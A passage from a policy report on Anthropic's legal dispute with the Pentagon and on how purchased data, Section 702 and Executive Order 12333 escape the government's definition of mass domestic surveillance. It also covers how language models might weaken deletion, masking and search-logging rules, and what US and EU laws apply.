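On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, he points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

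Two days after the government's filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said this was because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither restriction is one of the two bans that Anthropic had insisted on keeping. Michael may have been thinking of the company's general policy, which forbids battlefield management, but Lin found that Anthropic had offered to drop most of its restrictions for the Pentagon.

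For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from contractors' work for it, while Lin's order protects Anthropic against the wider ban. Contractors may generally still use Claude for unrelated business. Steptoe notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### Purchased data

The Pentagon says it doesn't carry out mass domestic surveillance, and OpenAI says its contract forbids it. Both statements depend on what "mass domestic surveillance" covers. Most people would probably include a government database of the daily movements of millions of Americans, but the Pentagon does not count such a collection if it bought the data.

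The distinction comes from constitutional law. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Government agencies argue that these rulings cover only records they compel a company to produce. If a weather app sells the same information to a data broker, an agency can buy it without a warrant.

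Just Security gives several examples of the military buying commercial data. In 2020, journalists reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes people's browsing histories and messages. The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much.

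The purchases began before chat models existed, and older software could already link records that shared a name or phone number. A language model can also connect records by their content, as Lermen and colleagues showed with forum accounts. An analyst could ask it which people in a set of posts seem likely to join a protest against immigration raids. Under the Pentagon's definition, that search might not count as mass domestic surveillance even if it covered the whole country. A contract that banned mass domestic surveillance without defining it might therefore not prevent the search.

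A definition based on results would close this gap. It could cover any search through the records of many Americans whom nobody suspects of anything, however the government got those records. The Pentagon could reasonably object that such a rule would also cover some harmless work, such as using anonymous location data to plan an evacuation. An exception for work that does not single out individuals would allow most of this work.

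### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans' messages

The government also doesn't count foreign intelligence programmes as mass domestic surveillance, even though they collect Americans' messages. Section 702 of a 2008 surveillance law lets the National Security Agency (NSA) target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025. When an American emails one of them, the NSA can collect the message. The agency has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it holds. If each target had exchanged messages with three Americans, and none of those Americans had been in touch with another target, the NSA would have messages from about a million Americans.

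Executive Order 12333 is broader and allows agencies to collect communications overseas in bulk, without naming a target or getting a court's approval. Under one programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Several rules are supposed to protect the Americans whose messages end up in these databases. Just Security argues that language models weaken three of them:

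- **Deletion.** Agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official decides in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft such justifications by the thousand, and the official might sign them with little thought.
- **Masking.** Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name must make a formal request. A model might work out the name from the rest of the report, leaving no request on file.
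- **Search records.** An analyst who searches Section 702 data for a particular American leaves a record of the search term. A question such as "Who is organising the march?" contains no American's name, but the answer may.

These predictions do not show that the NSA has used a model in any of these ways. But the rules had already failed without AI. The FBI has searched databases that include Section 702 material millions of times for information about Americans. The court that supervises the programme called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested at protests. Some of the new problems have fairly simple remedies. For example, an agency could log every question to a model and treat any answer that identifies an American as a search for that person.

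It would be harder to check whether the model's answers are right. If it flags a woman as a future attacker and she never attacks anyone, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something changed her mind.

### Laws that bind the user

Unlike a supplier's policy, a law that restricts the user applies whether an agency runs Claude, Llama or its own model. The main US proposal on purchased data, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

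A related bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would also reform foreign intelligence collection and was still pending in summer 2026. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 while Congress argued over its renewal, but the programme continued under approvals the surveillance court had already given. The Just Security writer works at the Brennan Center, a legal research and campaign group that supports the bill, and argues that Congress should go further and deal with AI directly. Congress could require agencies to show that the rules on deletion, masking and searches still work when they use language models.

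Rules made by the executive branch are easier to change. A 2024 policy on purchased data promises extra protection for "sensitive" collections but lets each agency decide which collections qualify. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security also left agencies a lot of discretion, and the Trump administration revoked it in June 2026. Its replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. Because a president can withdraw the Pentagon's policies without a vote, it is hard for the Pentagon to argue that they are an adequate substitute for contractual limits.

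The European Union has gone further for civilian uses. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned both suppliers and users from certain practices, including some forms of social scoring, building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and predicting crimes solely from a person's profile. It also bans inferring political opinions from biometric data, such as faces, but not from someone's messages, a task language models do well. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, partly covers such cases by treating political opinions as specially protected information that organisations may process only on limited grounds.

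However, the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security, and the GDPR does not cover national security either. A European intelligence agency that used a model to search its own citizens' messages would therefore be subject mainly to its own country's laws and courts, and to the European Convention on Human Rights.
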